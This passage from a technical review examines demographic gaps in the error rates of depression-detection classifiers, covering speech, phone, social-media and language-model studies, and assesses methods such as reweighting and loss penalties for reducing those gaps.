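| Program | Race, mothers with their children | Race, patients with clinicians | Sex, patients with clinicians |
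|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.727 | 0.541 | 0.741 |
| Facial muscle movements | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.979 |
| Head and face motion | 0.686 | 0.545 | 0.796 |
| Muscle movements and motion together | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.802 |

The program based on facial muscle movements had the worst race ratio for the mothers and the best for the patients. The paper's conclusion mistakenly swaps the two groups, describing the neural network and the combined program as comparable for the patients and the combined program as fairer for the mothers.

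The two settings also differ in their definition of depression. The mothers counted as depressed if they had been treated for depression and currently had marked symptoms, while the comparison group had no such history and at most mild symptoms. The patients had all been diagnosed with depression when treatment began, and the classifier had to tell whether they were still depressed at each interview, according to a clinician's rating.

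The ratios do not show which group fared worse or by which kind of error. The race figures for the patients also depend on only 16 interviews with seven people who were not White. Suppose these seven were not depressed in 6 of the 16 interviews, and that the false positive rate for White patients was 40%. With 2 false positives in the 6 interviews, the ratio of false positive rates would be 0.83. With 1, it would be 0.42. A single interview could therefore change the ratio by more than the difference between the best and worst programs in the table.

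The programs were not very accurate either. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.63 for the patients and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the mothers.

### Phone data

Adler and colleagues used phone data collected from 650 Americans between 2019 and 2021. For 16 weeks, an app recorded location, screen use and estimated sleep. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 every three weeks, and a score of 10 or more counted as depression. The study deliberately recruited many people with symptoms, so 46% of the records met this threshold. Of the participants, 482 were women, 534 were White and 61 were Black.

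The best model had an overall AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUC was 0.52 for men and 0.50 for Black participants, so it could not distinguish depressed Black participants from healthy ones.

Adler and colleagues also measured what they call ranking bias, or how often a depressed person from one group receives a higher risk score than a healthy person from another. Depressed men scored higher than healthy women only 52% of the time. The two groups therefore scored about the same, although the paper's discussion describes the model as giving depressed men lower scores than healthier women. Depressed people from other racial groups scored higher than healthy Black participants only 48% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

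These results imply that a single threshold would produce more misses among men and more false alarms among women and Black participants. The racial pattern matches that of the perinatal models Wong and colleagues tested, which had a lower FNR for minority patients and flagged them more often.

The differences became small when Adler and colleagues accounted for age, income, insurance and employment. On a scale from 0 to 1, healthy Black participants scored about 0.01 higher than healthy White ones, and depressed men about 0.01 lower than depressed women. Part of the apparent gap by race may therefore be a gap by income or employment.

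Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, found a gap in the other direction, using call logs from 34 men and 21 women. Their label was general mental health, split at the median, which is related to depression but not the same. The most accurate of five models correctly classified 87% of men and 71% of women.

In this study, "positive" means good mental health, so a false positive is a missed case, a person with poor mental health whom the model labels as having good mental health. The gap in false positive rate was 33 points, while the gap in true positive rate was below 1 point. Women's lower accuracy suggests that the model missed poor mental health more often in women. The study included only 55 people, so this evidence is weak. False positive rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers define "positive"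 the same way.

### Language models

Spitale and colleagues asked three chatbots, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Llama 2 and Bard, to rate interview transcripts from DAIC-WOZ and its extended version on the PHQ-8 scale. They used a plain prompt and two prompts that mentioned the participant's gender in different ways. Newer models have since replaced these chatbots, so the results are of historical interest.

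This gives 18 comparisons of accuracy between women and men. Accuracy was higher for women in nine and higher for men in nine. The direction depended mainly on the chatbot:

| Chatbot | More accurate for women | More accurate for men |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Bard | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In one of ChatGPT's six results, accuracy was nearly equal, at 79.1% for women and 79.2% for men. Its largest gaps were in the extended interviews. With the plain prompt, it correctly classified about 78.5% of men and 62.5% of women there. But it flagged women about 16 times as often as men, so it flagged at most about 6% of the men. Its accuracy for men was therefore within about 6 points of what it would have been if it had flagged none of them. Accuracy alone would suggest that ChatGPT worked better for men, although it would have found very few of the depressed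 men.

The paper's "recall" figures match its accuracy figures, apart from rounding. Averaging recall over the depressed and non-depressed classes, weighted by class size, produces this match. The figures are therefore not the true positive rate (TPR) and don't show how many depressed people the classifier missed.

Implicitly mentioning gender in the prompt also reversed ChatGPT's gender gap. On the original interviews, it flagged women 1.15 times as often as men with the plain prompt, but only 0.67 times as often with the prompt that implicitly mentioned gender. This fits Lin's finding that small changes to the instructions can greatly change whom a language model flags.

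### Where the direction reverses

The next table collects the gender results. For Bailey and Plumbley, it uses the two networks above.

| Study | Data | Worse overall performance | More misses | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and colleagues | Reddit posts | Women | Unclear | Women |
| Bailey and Plumbley, usual data | Speech | Men | Men | Women |
| Bailey and Plumbley, balanced data | Speech | Men or women, depending on the network | Men or women, depending on the network | Equal, or men |
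| Yang and colleagues, preferred version | Speech | Men, slightly | About equal | Men, slightly |
| Estevez and colleagues | Speech | Women | Unclear | Unclear |
| Adler and colleagues | Phone sensors | Men | Men | Women |
| Park and colleagues | Call logs | Women | Probably women | About equal |
| Spitale and colleagues | Interview transcripts | Depends on the chatbot | Unclear | Unclear |

Classifiers don't perform consistently worse overall for either gender, but the gaps in error rates are a little more consistent. Three studies (Reddit, speech and phone sensors) trained a classifier on unmodified data and reported which gender had the higher false positive rate. It was women in all three, and in two of them men had the higher false negative rate. Women had a higher rate of depression labels in the speech data, so a classifier that learned this difference would produce the same pattern.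 The perinatal models are consistent with this explanation, since they more often flagged the group with more positive screens. The pattern weakens or reverses when developers change the training data or the inputs to remove information about gender.

The results by race are more consistent on overall performance. Classifiers using tweets, Facebook posts or phone sensors generally performed worse for Black people or people of colour. The exception is Multitask, where women of colour had the highest F1 of any group. Fewer results show the kind of error. Phone and health-record models produced more false positives for Black or minority patients, but the Twitter and video results don't show the direction of the errors, and the Facebook models flagged nobody as depressed.

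### Which explanations researchers have tested

The most common explanation for a gap is that the training data contain too few people from the group with more errors. White users were over-represented in both Twitter collections, and CLPsych's training data had no Hispanic men. Aguirre and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing equal numbers of users from each group and gradually increasing the total. Accuracy improved for every group, but errors remained more common for people of colour than for White users.

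The next table shows each group's F1 score for Multitask with all the data, and after rebalancing it to either the mix of people that one of the surveys would predict or equal numbers from each group.

| Group | All data | Matched to survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

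Using equal numbers from each group cut the gap between White men and men of colour from 38 points to 20, mostly because White men's score fell by 15 points. Matching the survey helped men of colour more, raising their score by 11 points, but it lowered White men's by 9.

In two further experiments, training only on Black Facebook users did not improve predictions for them, and training only on women gave Reddit models almost no advantage on women (0.707 against 0.702). Adler and colleagues also found no sign that smaller groups had lower AUCs. So having fewer examples than other groups does not explain much of the gap, though every group may have had too few. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that models might need more data to learn the patterns of depression in Black people than in White people.

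Another explanation is that people in different groups express depression in different words. The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from comparing posts, not from experiments. Aguirre and colleagues found that depressed Twitter users used first-person pronouns more often than other users, except among people of colour in CLPsych and men of colour in Multitask. The classifiers also did worse in groups where such markers were less common among depressed users. This agrees with the later Facebook result, which used a questionnaire instead of an announced diagnosis to identify depression.

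Sherman and colleagues found that some words on Reddit predicted depression in one gender and its absence in the other. "My mum" predicted depression in men and its absence in women, while "my son" did the reverse. "Gay" and "my husband" predicted the absence of depression in men. Sherman and colleagues suggest that men who are comfortable discussing their sexuality online are in better mental health, but did not test this. A single model for everyone has to interpret each of these words the same way for men and women, which will be wrong for one gender.

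De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, disputes the interpretation of the Facebook result that depression may not show in Black people's language at all. He argues that the result may apply only to public posts. Many people hide their feelings on social media because they fear judgement, and Black users may have more reason to do so because depression can be linked to experiences of racism. On this view, the markers would appear in private conversation. Rai also mentioned stigma as a possible cause. Comparing the same people's public posts with their private messages or interviews would test the argument. If De Freitas is right, a classifier that works from interviews could have a much smaller racial gap than one that works from posts.

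Voices differ between groups for reasons unrelated to depression, which for men and women are mostly anatomical. Of the 20 voice measurements that Yang and colleagues found most informative about depression, 11 also differed significantly between women and men. The five most informative, four of them measures of pitch, were also among the 20 that best distinguished gender. A classifier that relies on pitch may therefore be partly detecting gender. Bailey and Plumbley tested this most directly in their balancing experiment. Their results suggest that the mel-spectrogram, which emphasises pitch, makes the problem worse. Balancing reduced DepAudioNet's overall F1 by about 14%, but changed that of the raw-audio networks by less than 5% in either direction. They warn that they tested only one dataset and one basic design.

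For models that use phone data, the proposed cause of the gaps is that the same behaviour relates to depression differently in different groups. Adler and colleagues tested this by estimating the relationship for each behaviour in each group. People who divided their time more evenly among places were less likely to be depressed if their family earned 60,000 to 99,999 dollars a year, but more likely if it earned under 20,000 dollars. Heavy phone use in the morning was associated with less depression at ages 18 to 25 and more at 65 to 74. A model trained on all groups together learns the majority's relationship and applies it to everyone else.

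Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for stressful reasons, such as dealing with benefit offices or doing essential work during the pandemic, but the data cannot show why anyone travelled. The reversals were clearest by income, age and insurance. These reversals may contribute to the racial gap if income differs by race in the sample, but they don't explain the gender gap.

Differences in severity can produce an FNR gap even when a classifier treats equally ill people alike, but this explanation has the least evidence. In the DAIC-WOZ training data, women's average PHQ-8 score was 7.4 and men's was 5.6, a difference that just missed statistical significance. These averages include people without depression, so they do not show whether the depressed women were more severely ill than the depressed men. The data also include only 17 depressed women and 14 depressed men,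 too few to compare FNRs at similar PHQ-8 scores.

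## Sexual orientation and disability

Researchers have tested depression classifiers for gaps by sexual orientation or disability far less often than by gender or race. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of phone- and wearable-sensing research from 2018 to 2022 in which 5% of studies looked for unequal harm to people with sensitive attributes. Of those, 90% considered only gender and age, so about one in 200 of all the studies reviewed considered any other attribute. Much of the other evidence comes from language models given a patient's identity in a prompt, which provides little evidence of how well classifiers assess real members of these groups.

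### Prevalence and access to care

Depression seems to be more common among non-heterosexual people and disabled people. Zhang and colleagues planned to test both attributes because earlier studies had found these higher rates. The size of the difference depends on how depression is counted. For example, a large American study of sexual and gender minority adults, described by Consultant360, a news site for clinicians, counted depression only if a person's health record contained at least two separate entries for it.

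Depression labels based on medical records miss people who avoid doctors. According to *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, 18% of LGBTQIA+ people avoid care because they fear mistreatment, and 16% report discrimination in health care. These figures are not about sexual orientation alone, since LGBTQIA+ also covers transgender and intersex people. If 20% of a group were depressed but 18% of its members never saw a doctor, records would show a prevalence of at most 16.4%, assuming that depressed members avoided doctors as often as the rest.

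The records study also adjusted for income and employment. This helps isolate the effect of belonging to a minority, but an auditor who compares accuracy or PPV needs the unadjusted prevalence.

Disabled people may see doctors often and still have undiagnosed depression. A doctor may attribute a patient's tiredness or withdrawal to the disability and not look for another cause, a mistake that clinicians call diagnostic overshadowing.

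### What a miss and a false flag cost

If a gay or bisexual person avoids doctors, a phone-based classifier may be their only prompt to get assessed for depression, so a false negative may harm them more than it would harm someone who has regular check-ups. But a correct flag is also less useful to them, because they still have to be willing to go for the assessment.

A false positive can force patients who are not open about their sexual orientation to either tell a stranger or hide something the clinician would want to know, because the follow-up conversation will probably cover relationships and family. Disclosure is riskier if the result goes to a university or an employer. The main American diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a classifier with a higher false positive rate for gay people would repeat that mistake in a milder form.

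If a doctor attributes a disabled person's symptoms of depression to the disability and a classifier also misses the depression, both have failed for related reasons. A false positive can do the opposite harm, when symptoms of a disability are mistaken for depression. Someone whose exhaustion comes from an undiagnosed illness might then get antidepressants while the search for a physical cause stops. These consequences are plausible but have not been measured.

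### Tests on people who reported their orientation or disability

The student phone-sensing audit compared heterosexual students with a "non-heterosexual" group that combined gay, bisexual and asexual students. An appendix gives a few results for this group. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Saeb classifier first-generation status as an extra input, it had a significant FNR gap by sexual orientation in two fewer years. The original classifier, one of the six weak ones, must therefore have had such a gap in at least two of the four years.

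Giving the classifiers sexual orientation as an input did not reduce the number of years with an FNR gap by orientation for any of the eight, and it added one year for three of them. The paper also states that adding first-generation status to the stronger Xu_interpretable classifier worsened fairness by sexual orientation, but its tables show no new significant gap by orientation.

The audit had too few disabled students to compare. Adler and colleagues had a larger group, with 72 of 650 participants giving "disability" as their employment status. Their model gave higher risk scores to people on disability whether or not they were depressed. Among healthy participants, the score was about 0.01 higher than for employed people (95% interval 0.00 to 0.02), after adjusting for age, income and other attributes. A single threshold would therefore produce slightly more false positives and fewer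 false negatives for people on disability, but Adler and colleagues set no threshold and so report no FNR or FPR.

Their analysis of daily movement is more informative. One standard deviation more regularity in daily movement was associated with about 15% lower odds of depression among employed participants, but about 55% higher odds (interval 23% to 93%) among those on disability. The model used regular movement as a sign of good mental health for everyone, so among people on disability it tended to give lower scores to those who were more likely to be depressed.

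Measuring the error rates would require a larger audit. If 46% of the 72 people on disability were depressed, as in the whole sample, that would be about 33 people. A measured false negative rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

### Identity labels in prompts

Some researchers work around the shortage of data by attaching invented identities to real text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested 14 models on eight collections of mental health text. In one collection, the models classified emails from cancer patients as showing depression or not. Each email appeared in 60 versions that differed only in the stated identity of the writer. Five versions gave a sexual orientation (heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, pansexual or asexual), and 24 combined several attributes, as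 in "homosexual Black female".

In this design, the email and its correct answer stay the same, so unequal prevalence is not a problem and any difference in FNR or FPR comes from the label's effect on the model. Wang and colleagues report that the models predicted mental health problems more often for LGBTQ+ writers, for example in response to a sentence about feeling isolated and misunderstood by peers. They do not give error rates for each orientation.

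The equalized odds score, where 0 is best, averages over all the social factors. On the emails, GPT-4 scored 10.1% and MentalRoBERTa, a smaller model trained on mental health posts, scored 28.0%. MentalRoBERTa had the higher F1, at 94.3% against 91.9%, so choosing the model with the best F1 would have led to a larger average gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

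The method measures only one possible source of bias. A classifier could ignore the label "bisexual" and still miss depression in bisexual people because they describe it in different words or because its training data contained few of them.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers to mental health questions when the user states no identity, says they are straight, or says they are LGBTQIA+. The straight condition is a useful control because it separates the effect of mentioning any orientation from the effect of mentioning a minority one. The researchers judged the answers for stereotyping, completeness and unnecessary focus on identity. ChatGPT did not classify users in this study, so there are no error rates.

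### Six to seven times as many referrals

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended mental health assessments for patients described as LGBTQIA+ about six to seven times as often as expected.

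Accounts differ on what "expected" means. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* uses "other groups" as the comparison, while Down To Earth's news report *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* uses what was clinically indicated. The first compares how often groups are flagged, as demographic parity does. The second compares the number of people flagged with the number who should have been. Neither is an error rate, because neither separates patients who needed an assessment from those who did not.

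Because all versions of a case have the same clinical details, the share p of patients who need an assessment is also the same. The difference in the share recommended is then

p × (difference in TPR) + (1 − p) × (difference in FPR)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients need a mental health assessment. A model recommends one for 50 patients when the case states no identity, and for 325 when it describes the patient as LGBTQIA+. That is 6.5 times both the number recommended without a stated identity and the number who need an assessment. Some of the 275 extra recommendations could go to patients who need an assessment, or all of them could go to patients who don't.

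| | No identity stated | LGBTQIA+, finds more who need it | LGBTQIA+, finds no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 50 | 325 | 325 |
| Of these, patients who need it | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| FNR | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| FPR | 2.1% | 29.2% | 31.1% |

The FPR rises steeply in both cases because only 50 patients can be correct referrals. A sixfold increase in referrals almost certainly means many more false positives, unless the model missed most of the patients who needed help when their identity was not stated. The FNR could change a lot or not at all.

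The higher rate of depression among LGBTQIA+ people could justify some increase based on orientation, but a sixfold one is hard to defend. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, a group's average must rise by 1.2 standard deviations for the share above a cutoff to go from 5% to 32.5%. That is more than four times the average difference between women and men. According to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found.

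*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, the same number of social labels and a version without any. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. OpenAI has since released newer models. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team behind the original study plans to try models in hospitals. If the researchers record which patients turn out to need an assessment, they could calculate error rates.

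### When a disability looks like depression

Five of the eight PHQ-8 questions ask about symptoms that a physical condition can cause: poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, trouble concentrating, and slowed or restless movement. These five questions can add up to 15 points, and the usual cutoff is 10. Someone with multiple sclerosis who scores 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for concentration and 2 for slowed movement gets a "depressed" label without reporting any low mood or loss of interest.

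Questionnaire labels that mistake physical symptoms for depression can make an audit prefer the worse classifier. Suppose that 40 of 200 disabled people are depressed and that the questionnaire labels all 40 correctly, but also labels 32 of the other 160 as depressed because of physical symptoms. One classifier relies on sleep and movement data, and another relies on what people say about their mood. Both flag 36 of the 40 depressed people and 10 of the 128 people correctly labelled as not depressed. The first also flags 28 of the 32 mislabelled people, while the second flags 4. The audit counts the 28 mislabelled people whom the second classifier doesn't flag as false negatives, so that classifier looks worse even though it is more accurate.

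| | Sleep and movement, measured | Sleep and movement, true | Mood, measured | Mood, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 11% | 10% | 44% | 10% |
| FPR | 8% | 24% | 8% | 9% |

A classifier that mistakes physical illness for depression can look far better than one that doesn't, because the questionnaire used to label the data also counts symptoms of physical illness as signs of depression. An auditor could recalculate the error rates with a label based only on the questions about mood, interest and self-worth. If the ranking of the two classifiers changes, the physical symptoms are influencing the result. However, this label could miss depressed people who mainly report physical symptoms.

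Adler and colleagues cite evidence that the PHQ-8 works similarly across demographic and socioeconomic groups, and think differences in self-reporting are unlikely to explain their results. This is some reassurance about age or income, but it may not extend to people with physical disabilities.

Language models may make a similar mistake. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, had five models judge 555 interviews about stressful experiences and compared the results with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. They searched the written explanations of one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, for certain phrases. Phrases about difficulty with work, social life or daily tasks were associated with positive results, and phrases about coping, support or preserved functioning were associated with negative ones.

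A disabled person who describes being unable to work might therefore be wrongly flagged as depressed, while a depressed person with good support might be missed. Zhu and colleagues did not compare disabled people with others, so these errors are hypothetical. They also warn that a model's explanation is not direct evidence of how it reached its answer. GPT-4.1 Mini was correct about depression 86% of the time, but only 81 of the 555 people had major depression, so a model that flagged nobody would have been correct 85% of the time.

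Speech classifiers also seem likely to raise more false alarms for people whose disabilities affect how they speak or reply. The cues that Estevez and colleagues identified include breathiness, slow replies and reduced movement in articulation, which they link to the slowing that accompanies depression. A stammer, a stroke or Parkinson's disease can also change speech in these ways, and a deaf person who follows the interviewer through captions or an interpreter will reply later for reasons unrelated to mood. Estevez and colleagues tested only gender and age, not disability.

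*Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) tested how well speech models detect cognitive impairment and depression in recordings from a dementia study. Performance varied with demographic and clinical factors, and some bias remained after the researchers balanced the data.

Speech recognition errors can affect classifiers that use automatic transcripts. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) describes speech recognition as often unusable for people with speech impairments and cites anecdotal reports of very high error rates for deaf speakers. Speech recognition has changed a great deal since then, so this indicates a risk, not a current error rate. Autistic people may show emotion differently, and some conditions reduce facial movement, so a video classifier that treats a still face as a sign of depression could produce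 false positives, but this is also a hypothesis.

### The privacy cost of finding out

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and Wang and colleagues note that most mental health datasets lack this information because of privacy concerns. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) discusses this problem in relation to technology's effects on queer communities. Asking people for the information creates a list that links their names to sexual orientation, disability and depression. If the list leaked, someone could lose a job or a family relationship, and in some countries could be prosecuted.

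Guessing users' sexual orientation is worse, because it assigns an orientation to people who never disclosed one and still produces a poor audit. The 2021 paper cites a study in which neural networks detected sexual orientation from photographs of faces more accurately than people did. Suppose a developer used such a program for an audit, 5% of users were not heterosexual, and the program was right about 90% of people in each group. About two-thirds of the people it labeled non-heterosexual would be heterosexual. If the true FNR were 40% for non-heterosexual people and 20% for others, and depression were equally common in both groups, the measured gap would be about 6 percentage points instead of 20.

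Publishing results can also reveal who is depressed. If a university reports an FNR of 100% for its three depressed students with a disability, anyone who can identify those students learns that they are depressed and that the classifier missed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest several protections, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. With a common setting, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. This changes the FNR by about 1.4 percentage points in a group of 100 depressed people but by 14 points in a group of 10, so in the smallest groups, enough noise to protect people also makes the FNR much less informative.

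A safer arrangement is to make the question optional, explain its purpose, and have an outside body hold the answers and run the comparison. The developer then never sees an individual's orientation or disability. But people who answer may differ from those who do not, especially if they are more comfortable with institutions.

### Broad categories and combined identities

"Disability" covers conditions that could affect a classifier in opposite ways. Suppose a phone-based classifier misses 5% of depressed people with limited mobility, because it counts staying at home as a sign of depression, and 45% of depressed deaf people, because it treats making few phone calls as normal. If there are equal numbers of depressed people in the two groups, their combined false negative rate is 25%. If the rate is also 25% for people without a disability, an audit that compares only people with and without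 a disability would find no gap, even though the classifier misses nearly half of depressed deaf people.

The disability category that Adler and colleagues used covers people whose employment status is "disability" and leaves out disabled people who have jobs. It may also include people who are on disability because of depression, so the group would be partly defined by the condition the model is trying to detect. The study excluded anyone who reported bipolar disorder or a psychotic disorder, so it cannot show how the model works for people with those disabilities. It also left out 288 of its 938 participants because they did not complete every round of questionnaires. If fatigue or an inaccessible app caused some of them to stop, the study lost disabled people whose data it especially needed.

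People who belong to several groups are even harder to study. Suppose that 10% of people are not heterosexual, 10% are disabled, and the two are unrelated, so 1% are both. An auditor needs 291 depressed people from a group to tell an FNR of 20% from one of 30%. At the 40% prevalence of the student data, the auditor would have to screen about 7,300 people to find 291 who are depressed and not heterosexual, and about 73,000 to find 291 who are also disabled.

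Adler and colleagues adjusted for all the attributes they studied at once, which estimates the average effect of each but does not test whether a combination has an effect of its own. A model could perform reasonably well on average for disabled people and for gay people, but poorly for gay disabled people.

Studies with invented patients can easily cover every combination of demographic traits. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten language models assessed patients with bowel problems under 34 sociodemographic descriptions. The odds of a recommended mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, an odds ratio of 1.50 would mean 27% for Black transgender women. The odds were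 also 1.49 times as high for patients described only as having a low income. Being transgender is distinct from sexual orientation, so the figures for transgender patients can't be applied to gay or bisexual patients.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had language models simulate patients with every combination of race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status. Demographic factors accounted for 70.3 percentage points of the variation between the groups' average results, and the choice of model for 1.5. Interactions between demographic factors mattered little compared with differences in how each model treated a given factor. The effects of a simulated patient's separate identities therefore roughly added together, which may not be true of real people.

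Auditors could screen fewer people if they recruited members of small groups directly, as Adler and colleagues did with people who had symptoms of depression. Clinics and community organisations could help recruit disabled, gay or bisexual participants. These participants would probably be more open about their identity and better supported than others in their group, so the measured FNR could still understate the rate for people who have told nobody.

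## Methods for reducing a gap and their side effects

A developer who finds a gap can change the classifier's training data, learning method, inputs or threshold. Most of these changes move errors between groups or trade misses for false alarms, without making the classifier better at recognising depression.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes some people count for more in training than others, so that depression appears equally common in every group. The weight for each combination of group and label is

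weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

Of the 2,000 people in the two invented age groups, 400 are depressed. If age and depression were unrelated, 200 of them would be younger adults and 200 would be older adults.

| | People | Expected if age and depression were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed younger adults | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
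| Depressed older adults | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Younger adults without depression | 700 | 800 | 1.14 |
| Older adults without depression | 900 | 800 | 0.89 |

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) works out how these weights affect logistic regression, a simple model that adds up its inputs to produce a risk score. If group membership is one of the inputs, the weights move each group's average score towards the overall prevalence, here 20%. A younger adult whose true risk is 50% then gets a score of 37%, and an older adult with the same risk gets 69%.

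The next table applies this shift to the bell curves used earlier, with the threshold kept at 41%.

| | FNR, younger | FNR, older | FPR, younger | FPR, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 20% | 42% | 10% | 2.8% |
| After reweighting | 28% | 28% | 6% | 6% |

Reweighting closes both gaps, but the classifier now misses 24 more younger adults with depression and 14 fewer older ones, so total misses rise by 10. The effect is the same as raising the threshold for younger adults to a true risk of about 54% and lowering it for older adults to about 23%.

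Ionescu and colleagues also tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets with error-free labels. In one set-up, depression prevalence was 13.5% in a minority group that made up 20% of the population, and 10% in the majority. Before reweighting, the minority's false negative rate (FNR) was 10.3 points lower than the majority's. Reweighting cut the gap to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from the minority's FNR rising from 30.7% to 36.8%, which meant 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal this harm.

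Reweighting affects the smaller group more because the overall prevalence is close to the majority's own, so the majority's scores barely change. The direction of the change also depends on the labels. If doctors under-record depression in a minority, its prevalence looks low, and reweighting raises its scores, which may correct some of the error.

Resampling balances the training data by dropping or duplicating people's records. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* compares it with counterfactual inference on DAIC-WOZ speech. Subsampling cut the 142 training interviews to 76, with 19 from each combination of gender and label. Counterfactual inference trains a small extra model with gender as its only input, then subtracts that model's contribution from the full classifier's prediction.

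| Speech model | Method | Correct, of 47 people | Women's flag rate divided by men's | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32 | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| First | Subsampling | 31 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| First | Subtracting gender | 33 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Second | None | 38 | 1.92 | 0.78 |
| Second | Subsampling | 36 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Second | Subtracting gender | 39 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Depression was about equally common in the women and men of the test set, so a ratio near 1 is a reasonable target. Subsampling came closest, but F1 fell because the models trained on little more than half the data. Subtracting gender overcorrected, so both models then flagged men more often than women. The paper reports that this method shrank the accuracy gap from 2.9 to 1.3 points in the first model and from 3.4 to 0.7 in the second. With 24 women and 23 men in the test set, each change amounts to one more woman classified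 correctly.

Reweighting can also push a classifier towards flagging very few people. In *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, reweighting brought the FPR close to zero in every group, so an auditor who checked only false positives would have picked the reweighted model. But its median TPR across ethnic groups fell to between about 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods.

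### Changing what training rewards

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its scores move away from the labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on it. Two alternatives give that group more. The worst-group loss trains only on the group with the highest loss at that moment:

loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

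The penalty method keeps the ordinary loss and adds a charge for the widest difference between any two groups:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × the largest difference between two groups' losses

The penalty is the difference between the groups' average losses multiplied by λ, a weight the developer chooses. The classifier can reduce it by getting worse for the better-served group. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group with an average loss of 0.8, the other 10% have an average loss of 0.5, and λ is 0.3. The overall average loss is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.09, for a total of 0.86. If the smaller group's loss rose to 0.8, the total would fall to 0.80, so training would push the classifier toward this change. Minimizing the worst-group loss would not push toward it, since the largest loss is 0.8 either way, but would not prevent it either.

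*U-Fair* trains a model to predict each of the eight PHQ-8 answers as a separate task. It weights the tasks differently for women and men, on the grounds that they differ in which symptoms they report.

### A gap closed by flagging nearly everyone

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (September 2025) tested both losses on DAIC-WOZ transcripts, using 186 interviews to compare genders and 184 to compare races. The classifier was Mental-RoBERTa, a language model trained on mental health text and then trained further on the interviews. It classified each transcript by majority vote over overlapping 300-word pieces.

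The next table gives the results by race. The FPRs follow from the published TPRs and balanced accuracies.

| | Hispanic | African American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix: TPR | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| No fix: FPR | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| No fix: balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Worst-group loss: TPR | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Worst-group loss: FPR | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| Worst-group loss: balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
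| Penalty: TPR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Penalty: FPR | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Penalty: balanced accuracy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With the penalty, the classifier found almost every depressed person in every group, and the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) were about 2 percentage points or less. But it also flagged about 84% of the people without depression, which is close to flagging everyone. Precision (PPV) for Hispanic participants was 0.12, about what random selection would give, since 3 of the 28 were depressed.

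The way the researchers tuned the penalty probably contributed. They tried five values of λ and kept the one with the smallest gap in "equalized odds", but their version of that score ignores false positives, so a classifier that flags almost everyone can still score well.

The worst-group loss is the better of the two, as the paper concludes, but it also has side effects. For African American participants, the TPR rose by 28 points and the FPR by about 25, so the classifier flagged more of them as depressed, but balanced accuracy hardly changed. White participants had more false negatives and more false positives. Balanced accuracy clearly improved only for Hispanic participants, and that result is based on three depressed people, too few to show much.

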